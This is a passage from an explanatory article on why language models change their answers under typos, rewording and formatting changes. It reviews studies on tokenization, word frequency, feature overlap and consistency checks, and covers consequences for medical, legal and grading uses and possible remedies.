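If typos hurt models by splitting words into smaller pieces, then splitting correctly spelt text should hurt them about as much. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested this by feeding Chinese text to Qwen2.5 7B one character at a time. Accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on a Chinese version of MMLU and from 78.8% to 76.8% on maths problems. These losses are small, but most Chinese characters have their own meaning, so splitting Chinese text into characters is less disruptive than splitting English words into letters. The hidden states of Llama 2 also suggest that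 splitting alone does less harm than typos, since the model recovered split words much more often when they were correctly spelt.

Another test is to change only the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same design, starting values and sources of text, but different tokenizers. They then asked simple questions that nearly all the models could answer, such as what the capital of France is, in original and altered versions. The table shows how much accuracy fell, as a share of accuracy on the original English questions.

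| Tokenizer | Typos and other noise | Spelling and grammar errors | Decorative letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (reads bytes) | 14% | 4% | 53% |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 8% | 51% |
| XGLM | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 8% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 11% | 59% |
| Average of all fourteen | 15% | 11% | 53% |

The model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, handled spelling and grammar errors well but was no better than average with noise. TokenMonster, which did best overall, does use tokens, but it gives a word the same tokens more consistently than other tokenizers do, for example whether or not a space comes before it. Its model also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, so the steadiness may have come with a loss of accuracy.

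A typo can cause an error even when it doesn't split a word into several tokens. "Week" and "weak" are both common words with their own tokens, but when one of the misspellings changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the fourteen models no longer answered correctly.

The decorative letters are the clearest case of a difference in input format. Computers have separate codes for ordinary letters and decorative versions, such as letters inside circles. People read both as the same letter, but most of the models lost about half their accuracy when the text used decorative letters. XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts them to ordinary letters, lost only 11%. Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones also lowered accuracy, by 11% on average.

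These results come from only 40 basic questions in English. The byte model also saw less text in training, because each model received the same number of tokens and a byte covers less text than most tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount of training text did not explain the differences in robustness.

Reading characters rather than tokens helps more when the damage is severe. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, gave the same final training to four encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into one list of numbers. They then measured how well the distances between sentences matched people's similarity ratings. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the encoder that reads characters kept 70% of its original score, while the three that read tokens kept between 49% and 55%. When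 they deleted words instead, all four encoders did about equally well.

At that rate, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, which is far more noise than usual. The character encoder still lost 30% of its score, which splitting can't explain. The number of changed tokens doesn't fully predict the damage either. When word-level and character-level edits changed the same number of tokens, the word-level edits moved the representation about three times as far.

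*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found a larger advantage for models that read bytes, which lost much less accuracy under character noise than versions of Llama 3.2 did. However, the paper introduced one of the byte models itself, and the two groups differed in design as well as input.

Splitting therefore explains part of the sensitivity, but much of it remains when splitting is removed. Typos disturbed even the small GPT-2 that Suresh and colleagues trained to read single characters. Its training data contained no typos, which suggests that training matters too.

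### Training frequency

The word "young" appears constantly in a model's training text, and "youneg" almost never does. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that such differences in frequency affect everything a model does, because its main training task is to predict the next word of text from the internet. They expect a model to do better when the task, the answer or the input is common, even if the task follows a fixed rule that should make frequency irrelevant.

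Their argument about answers uses the same rule that Gibson and colleagues applied to human readers:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(answer) × P(input | answer)

Suppose the task is to decode a cipher in which every message has exactly one solution. The last factor is then zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how likely the right one is as English. But a model has only a rough estimate of that factor, so several answers remain possible, and the one that most resembles ordinary text has an advantage.

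To test this, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct answers were either real sentences from a news site or unlikely sentences made from them by replacing some of the words and shuffling the result. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the real sentences correctly but only 13% of the unlikely ones.

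How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order. In a large sample of web text, the phrase "alphabetical order" was about 150 times as common as "reverse alphabetical order". For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Token splitting can't explain this pattern, because the model received the same kinds of words for both orders.

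For typos, the relevant factor is how common the input is, and its effect was weaker. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences into rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues had predicted the weaker effect, because an unusual answer is at a disadvantage whenever the model is unsure, but an unusual input should matter only if the model needs to have learned something about that particular input.

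Reasoning before answering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder. No replication found so far covers later reasoning models, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

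Ciphers are an unusual use of a language model, but rare wording also seems to hurt with ordinary questions. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had a language model rewrite maths problems in common and in uncommon words. They measured how common a sentence of K words is by the geometric mean of its word frequencies:

frequency of sentence = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

The comparison used 738 pairs of rare and common wordings that three annotators agreed had the same meaning as the original. DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.6% of the problems in the rare wording and 71.5% in the common wording. The corresponding rates were 60.7% and 68.7% for GPT-4o mini, and 80.5% and 88.8% for Llama 3.3 70B.

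These gains of about 8 points may not be due to frequency alone. The instructions for the rewrites were to use "less common, more complex words" in one version and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so people might also have solved more of the simpler ones. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common version too. This is surprising, because some answers change even when a model gets the same question twice.

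*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests grammar instead of problem solving, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. Rare words lowered accuracy much more for some grammatical rules than for others. When six models gave yes-or-no judgements, their average accuracy on one kind of passive sentence fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest. For questions containing words such as "ever", it fell only from 96.3% to 94.2%.

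This difference makes sense because people need to know the verb to tell that "she was admired" is grammatical and "she was smiled" is not. A person who had never seen the verb would have to guess too. But "Has she ever left?" is grammatical and "She has ever left" is not, whatever the verb means. The models seem to have kept the rule but lost information about individual words.

If training history is the cause, more training on damaged text should help even when the tokenizer stays the same. Tao and colleagues found that it did when they trained several language models further on noisy text. They compared each model's next-token probabilities for clean text and for text with 10% of characters replaced, and the average divergence between the two fell from 0.30 to 0.17 after the extra training. The benefit for the models' answers varied by task, and the models didn't all improve in the same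 way.

Frequency also affects people, who read common words faster than rare ones. A model that does worse with rare spellings may have had too little training on them, and need not represent language differently from people.

### Overlapping features

A model may need to represent more features of a text than its hidden states have dimensions. It can do this by using overlapping directions for different features, but then a change to one feature also affects others.

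Suppose a hidden state consists of just two numbers. If it stores only "horse" and "young", it can put them at right angles, and moving the state towards "young" leaves "horse" unchanged. If it also has to store "farm", the best it can do is to spread the three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction | Strength when the text is only about a horse | Strength after a push of 0.6 towards "young" |
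|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Young | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Farm | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.8 |

A feature's strength is the dot product of its direction and the hidden state, and the model treats the feature as absent if this is negative. The push was meant to change only "young", but it also lowered the strength of "horse" by 0.3. In general, a push of size s along one feature's direction changes another feature's strength by s × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions.

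In a hidden state with thousands of numbers, most angles between feature directions can be close to 90 degrees, so each of these side effects is small. If a change disturbs many features at random, the side effects mostly cancel. But a search can find disturbances that all weaken the same feature, just as it can find pixel changes that all raise the same score. Overlap between features should therefore matter more for adversarial examples than for typos.

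Nelson Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They showed that very small networks adopt it when each feature is rarely present, and that these networks become more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they pack in more features.

It is harder to tell whether this happens in full-sized language models, because nobody knows all the features they store. One approach relies on a side effect of superposition. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves, so it should react more strongly to a push along one feature than to a push of the same size split between two.

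Researchers tested this with the same rotations that revealed the activation plateaus. For pairs of directions, they found the smallest rotation with a clear effect and fitted the results to

(x / X)ᵖ + (y / Y)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the parts of the push in each direction, and X and Y are the sizes at which a push in only the first or only the second direction has a clear effect. Once the two directions are on the same scale, only the overall size matters if p is 2. If p is greater than 2, a mixed push has to be larger than a push in one direction to have a clear effect.

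The researchers obtained directions for concepts such as gender by comparing pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home". The average p was 2.42 for these directions and 2.03 for random ones. The concept directions gave similar results in six model families. These results fit the idea of overlapping features, but the effect is small. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a push along a single concept. The researchers also didn't test typos, so the experiment doesn't show that overlap makes models change their answers.

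Other evidence on overlap is just as indirect. The extra features that Suresh and colleagues found in text with typos could result from interference, but they would also appear if the model were considering several possible words. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the same tokenizer, and the models' average losses from altered text were 26%, 26% and 22%. Larger models normally have more dimensions, which should reduce overlap, but they may also store more features. That would leave the overlap about the same and could explain why the improvement was small.

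Even if overlap is a major cause of models' sensitivity to small input changes, it might not explain why models and people differ, because brains may also use the same cells to represent many things. To attribute the difference to overlap, researchers would have to show that interference is greater in models or that brains suppress it better.

### Strings that people cannot read

The image experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers can learn from patterns that people don't notice. If language models do the same with text, strings that look meaningless to people should have consistent effects on models, and the effects should carry over from one model to another.

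In 2023, Rimon Melamed and colleagues searched for strings that affect a model's output in nearly the same way as an ordinary prompt. Many of the strings they found were unintelligible to people. Some also worked on models that the search had not used, so not every such string depends on a quirk of one model.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) trained models to follow instructions using unreadable versions of a training set. These models performed about as well on ordinary instructions as models trained on the readable originals. As with the pictures that looked mislabelled, what the models learned from the strange material was useful on normal material.

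The resemblance may be superficial, though. In the fixed-rule image experiment, people could see nothing that pointed to the right class, but an unreadable string can still contain ordinary words. If "foal", "horse" and "young" appeared among symbols and broken words, a person asked to guess the question might well get it right, even if they would call the string gibberish. *Unnatural Languages* itself concludes that models filter out the noise and infer a meaning from the words that remain.

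McCoy and colleagues saw a similar reliance on individual words in their cipher tests. When GPT-4 decoded a rare cipher, it sometimes added code-related words that were not in the message. For example, it decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". The mention of ciphers in the instructions apparently influenced the answer more than the encoded letters did.

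To match the image experiment more closely, researchers could remove every recognisable word from the strings, or include words that suggest a different request from the one the string produces. If the strings still had their original effect, the keywords couldn't be responsible. Researchers would also need to ask people to guess what each string requests, because otherwise "unreadable" is only a judgement about how the string looks.

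Of the four causes, this one would be the strongest reason to say that models represent language differently from people, because models would be using information that people don't use at all. Current evidence shows that models respond to text that people would reject as nonsense, but they may be responding only to the familiar words in it.

### Restoring scrambled text

Token splitting doesn't seem to destroy the information in a word, because GPT-4 can unscramble letters. In 2023, Qi Cao and colleagues found that it could restore sentences almost perfectly even when all the letters within each word were out of order. It reduced the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, by 95%. Cao and colleagues note that people often find such text difficult.

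Two things could make this possible. First, models learn a lot about spelling even though they receive tokens rather than letters. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and it got 99.9% right. Second, the restored sentences were ordinary text, which training on next-word prediction favours. When GPT-4 was asked to put reversed sentences back in order, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one.

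More recent results show that models often fail to unscramble text, and that they do much better when they have clues to its meaning. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether models could restore the exact order of scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen3 14B restored 37.6% of the expressions in simplified Chinese and 11.6% of those in Korean, while GPT-4o restored 27.6% and 6.8%. As the researchers removed clues to the meaning, the success rate for common expressions fell from 61% to 20% and then to 8%.

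Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. Suresh and colleagues tested GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on MMLU questions with typos in 5% of the words. Its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos.

As with Llama 3.1 8B in the same experiment, typos may not have caused all of that loss. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words contained a typo, but only 6.1 more when 75% did.

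### Ignoring changes that matter

A model's preference for likely text helps it repair typos, but can also make it change words that were correct. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each of their likely sentences with a similar but implausible one, then encoded the sentences in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own" and "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the plausible sentence more often than the correct one.

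People do something similar with implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". But a person decoding a cipher letter by letter would have the word "owl" on paper and could decide whether to keep it. A model that goes straight to the answer has no intermediate result to check.

Negation is a more serious case because it can reverse the right answer. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found that BERT and similar models often completed a sentence the same way with or without "not". For example, they completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", as would be expected if a model relies on the association between birds and flying. Such a model would score as robust on a test that counts only changed answers, even though its answer should have changed.

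BERT is far smaller than current models, so this result doesn't tell us how often they overlook a negation. In the later tests by Haller and colleagues, negation impaired Llama 3.1 8B's own true-or-false replies but not the trained probes. The probes' success may not mean that the model understood the negation but failed to use it. A probe trained only on negated statements could succeed even if the model had ignored the "not" completely. It would only have to detect whether the statement without "not" was true and give the opposite answer every time. A probe that had to judge a mixture of negated and ordinary statements could not use this shortcut.

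## Deciding how far to trust a model's answer

How much a model's sensitivity matters depends on the decision someone faces, so a model can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A person with a single answer wants to know whether it is right. A hospital that plans to let a model reply to patients needs to know how it handles thousands of unedited messages. Other people have to decide whether to believe a benchmark score, or a probe that is supposed to read truth from hidden states.

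### Asking one question in several wordings

A user who doubts an answer can rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes. It's best to start a new conversation each time, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

In an invented example, someone asks a model 1,000 questions, each in several wordings, and calls an answer stable if every wording produces it. When the answers differ, the table counts the one given to the original wording.

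| | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 700 | 630 | 70 | 90% |
| Unstable answers | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75% |

Accepting only stable answers raises accuracy from 75% to 90%. It also discards 120 correct answers and keeps 70 wrong ones that the user can't detect by checking whether the answers agree. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it however the user phrases the question.

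The example also shows when an answer is worth checking. Let p be the probability that it is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that would find the error. Checking pays if

p × L > c

The probability p that a stable answer is wrong is 0.1, so checking is worthwhile if an error would be more than 10 times as bad as the inconvenience of checking. For an unstable answer, p is 0.6, so an error only has to be about 1.7 times as bad. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine should check even a stable answer.

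### How often consistent answers are wrong

Some real figures resemble the invented ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Accuracy was 82 to 87% on tasks where an agent used at most two different sequences of steps, and 41 to 65% where it used four or more. On hard tasks, however, the marking program scored 52 of 61 consistent results as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form, but more than half of the consistent results were still wrong.

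Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found an even weaker link. Fifty-three graduate students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard questions and collected 50 answers to each question. Ding later ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions and 10 answers to each. The table shows how often the most common answer was wrong on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, both overall and when at least 80% of the answers agreed.

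| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

GPT-4.1's error rate was hardly lower when agreement was high, because the model reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions. Some GPQA questions may have a faulty answer key, which would make all the models look worse than they are.

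The students repeated each question without rewording it. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same most common answer on only 56% of them and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Part of the agreement had come from the options' positions in the list. Changing the wording and the order of the options is therefore a better test of an answer than repeating the question in the same form, which can't reveal such effects.

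Another useful check is to ask the model about the opposite claim. A model that agrees with whatever the user suggests will look stable across paraphrases, but it will also agree with the opposite. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) found that every model it tested was less consistent between a claim and its opposite than between two paraphrases. Even with relevant evidence in the prompt, the answers of its Qwen and Llama models were fully consistent in only about three quarters of the pairs. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that an answer is right either, because a model can be consistently wrong.

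### Benchmark scores and probes

A benchmark score can stay almost the same while many of the answers behind it change. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks. They removed paraphrases that failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 pairs of questions and judged that 92 to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had the same meaning.

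The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The last column shows the share of questions for which the model got different verdicts on different wordings. On the two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, a switch between a wrong answer and no answer counts as a different verdict.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with mixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
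| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and with a majority vote across wordings. The verdicts differed between the two methods on 23.1% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

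A score from a single wording is thus a fair guide to a model's average accuracy, but it does not reliably show whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. It is also a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores, because one kind of edit was often enough to change the ranking of the open-weight models in Brittlebench. Faghih and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one.

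The share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording is useful to anyone who can't control how people will ask. The share it answers correctly in at least one wording is easier to misread. Faghih and colleagues treat this second share as an estimate of what a model knows but can't always retrieve, and in some cases it is about 30 percentage points above the ordinary score. But more wordings also give a model more chances to guess right. If it had a 20% chance of guessing right each time, at least one of five independent guesses would be right 67% of the time.

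The choice of test questions can matter more than their wording. Abinitha Gourabathina, who led the medical experiments described below, told MIT News that developers often test models on medical exam questions but use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

A probe's output needs the same caution, since Haller and colleagues found that probes usually get worse at separating true statements from false ones as the text becomes less familiar to the model. Anyone who relies on a probe should test it on the kind of text it will be used on, including text with typos, and should also check the cut-off score above which a statement counts as true. A probe's agreement with the model's answer isn't independent confirmation, because both depend on the same hidden states.

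### Medical advice

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in ways that should not affect treatment. They used 61 descriptions of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's gender matters. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message. Llama 3 8B then extracted three recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

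The models sampled their answers at random, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred even with identical input. The table shows the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, in percentage points. The last column gives the cases in which a model switched to recommending home care although clinicians had judged that the patient needed more.

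| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

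The changes of tone are the least certain evidence because they can change the medical information itself. A patient who says they "maybe" have chest pain is telling the doctor something different from one who says they have it. Llama 3 8B made these edits, so it may have altered other details too. Changes to typos, spacing and capitals don't have this problem, and although they affected the advice less, they still changed it in about one case in sixteen beyond the models' normal variation.

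Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other changes must have offset the wrong switches to home care. A hospital that compared only average accuracy would have missed those switches. The models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men when the messages contained extra spaces.

In a separate test on 1,333 written cases, Gourabathina and colleagues measured whether models named the right disease, both from the case description and in simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by about 7% on average in each of four formats. Different edits caused oddly similar losses. With the plain case descriptions, capitals reduced accuracy by 8.0% and typos by 7.0%, even though capitals leave every word correctly spelt. Something other than the edits, common to all the altered cases, may have contributed. The models are several generations old, and no repeat of the test with current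 ones was found.

The clinicians in that experiment judged what care patients needed, but they did not see the altered messages. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with the same families of models on altered cases. Three students read each version of a case, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The changes covered gender, tone and format, but not typos or spacing.

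They conclude that gender and tone affect models more than people. They measured mutual information, which is how well a decision about the original case predicts the decision about the altered one. It was higher for people, which they interpret as greater stability. But mutual information is also low when someone almost always gives the same answer. Suppose a model recommends home care in 2 of 100 cases and gives the same answer to both versions of every case. Its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. If people recommend home care in half the cases and change their minds in a fifth of them, equally often in each direction, theirs is 0.28 bits. The models in this experiment did recommend home care very rarely, so the conclusion may result from the measure rather than from a real difference in stability.

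For changes of format, the researchers counted changed decisions directly, and people's decisions changed more than the models' did. GPT-4 turned each case into a conversation by playing both doctor and patient, then summarised the conversation. Students reading the summaries recommended home care over 30% more often than students reading the original cases, while the models' recommendations stayed about the same. The summaries may have lost relevant facts, in which case the students were right to react. Some of the students' changes must also reflect differences between individuals, since different people read each version.

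### Legal questions and exam answers

At least one side has no lawyer in about three quarters of the twenty million civil cases that American state courts handle each year. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks are a poor measure of how well models would help people without lawyers, because experts have already selected and ordered the facts in the questions. To test rougher input, they gave three small OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams, either with a typo in every second, third or fourth word or with sentences about beautiful scenery around the question.

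Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But more typos did not always cause a larger loss, and with only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. They did not test lawyers on the altered questions, but they cite an experiment in which retired judges rated claims by lay people below those by lawyers, without knowing who had written each one. Poor writing can put people off too, although the lay people also reported the relevant facts less well.

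A model used for grading has to judge answers that contain other people's typos. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 72B grade students' short answers to science questions, then altered the answers to see whether its grades changed. Paraphrases and stray hyphens made almost no difference. Typos, scanning errors and unnecessary words made the grades less accurate, and synonyms reduced accuracy the most. But some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so a lower grade was sometimes fair. Deng and colleagues did not have teachers regrade the altered answers.

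None of these experiments shows how an experienced professional would respond to the typos that changed the models' answers. An institution could find out by giving both its staff and the model a sample of its own unedited messages and cleaned-up versions of them. It would need a separate test for deliberate attacks, because worst-case inputs are much harder to withstand than ordinary noise.

### What the remedies achieve

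The table compares five ways to reduce the problem. The results come from different models and tasks, so they show what each one achieved in its own tests, but not which would work best on the same questions.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input first | None from deleting hesitations in dictated questions (Hu and colleagues) | May replace a word that was right |
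| Vote across wordings | Gain of over 1 point in 5 of 52 tests (Faghih and colleagues) | Loss of over 1 point in 27 of 52; several runs per question |
| Have the model reword the question, then answer | 2.4 points more right answers from GPT-4.1 (Faghih and colleagues) | 28 points more wrong answers from Qwen3 8B |
| Send disputed answers to a person | Grading accuracy up from 77.4% to 81.1% (Deng and colleagues) | People grade 14.4% of answers instead of 1.8%; ten runs per answer |
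| Train on noisy text | Shift in next-token probabilities down from 0.30 to 0.17 (Tao and colleagues) | Requires access to the model's weights; uneven benefit |

There is little evidence on how much correcting the input helps, though it seems the obvious remedy. Ordinary spelling correction may well help more than deleting hesitations did. But a language model used as a corrector tends to produce likely text, so it can change a correct word, as GPT-4 did when it turned "otters" into "others". Showing users the corrected question before answering would let them catch many such mistakes and would take only a few seconds.

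Voting across wordings has been disappointing in tests that compared it with the original benchmark wording, which was usually written carefully and may have been in the models' training data. Voting did much better than the average wording. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% across wordings but scored 93.6% by majority vote, close to its 94.0% on the originals. Voting seems to protect against an unlucky wording without improving on a good one, so it may be more useful to people whose questions are unclear.

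When models reworded the question before answering, six of seven gave more right answers on SimpleQA. But in most of them, the number of wrong answers rose much more, because the models stopped declining questions they couldn't answer. Qwen3 8B went from 2.7% right and 48.3% wrong to 4.0% right and 76.3% wrong. That change is worse for a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer.

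Sending disputed answers to a person has the clearest benefit, but it gives people more work. In the grading experiment, the model graded each answer ten times and passed it on to a teacher if too few of the grades agreed. The table shows the results for grading answers as right or wrong under a loose and a strict agreement rule. Per 1,000 answers, the strict rule passed on 126 more and removed about 60 errors. With five possible grades, it passed on 388 more and removed about 184 errors. In both cases, the model had already graded about half of these extra answers correctly.

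Stopping as soon as enough answers agree can reduce the number of extra runs. Ding calculated that this would have cut runs by 60% with the same error rate.

Choosing a better model also helps. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models were more consistent across wordings, and that reasoning at length improved consistency further. In Brittlebench, however, reasoning helped little.

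### How much the sensitivity matters

Models' sensitivity to small input changes arguably matters less than the individual failures suggest. Light typos lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by less than a point, and paraphrases usually changed the models' average accuracy by less than 5 points. People are inconsistent too. In the MedPerturb experiment, three medical students were about 14% less likely to agree unanimously on a case than the four models. A clinic that replaced one reader with a model could get more consistent advice, even though typos sometimes change the model's answer.

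This argument is convincing for work that combines many answers, such as sorting customer comments. It is weaker for medical or legal advice, because each person gets one answer and acts on it.

Human mistakes also differ from person to person, so a colleague can often catch them. If two doctors each misjudge 10% of cases independently, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake when they read the same message, so a second copy adds little protection. Real doctors fall between independent judges and identical copies, since they learn from the same textbooks and can share misconceptions.

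Even a model from another company may not provide an independent check. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 questions. Both were wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (about 71%). Given how often each model chose each option, they would have matched on 38% by chance. The comparison is small, and faulty answer keys could explain some of the matches, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as confirmation.

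Users also can't easily foresee these errors. A person who can't make out a message usually knows it and asks what the writer meant. Models' answers sometimes mention typos, and several of GPT-4.1 nano's answers to the legal questions began with "Likely a typo". But a patient who writes in lower case has no reason to suspect that this could affect the advice, and gets no warning when it does.

Some users are also affected more than others. When Liu and colleagues rewrote MMLU questions in beginners' English and added heavy typos, GPT-5.2 scored 17 to 22 points lower than on clean text, though details lost in the rewriting may explain part of that. In a test of longer conversations, beginners' English and typos together lowered GPT-5.2's ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing each alone would have understated the loss. Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers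 may be less able to spot a wrong answer, and the same may be true of people who write this way. A good average across all users can hide much worse answers for these people.
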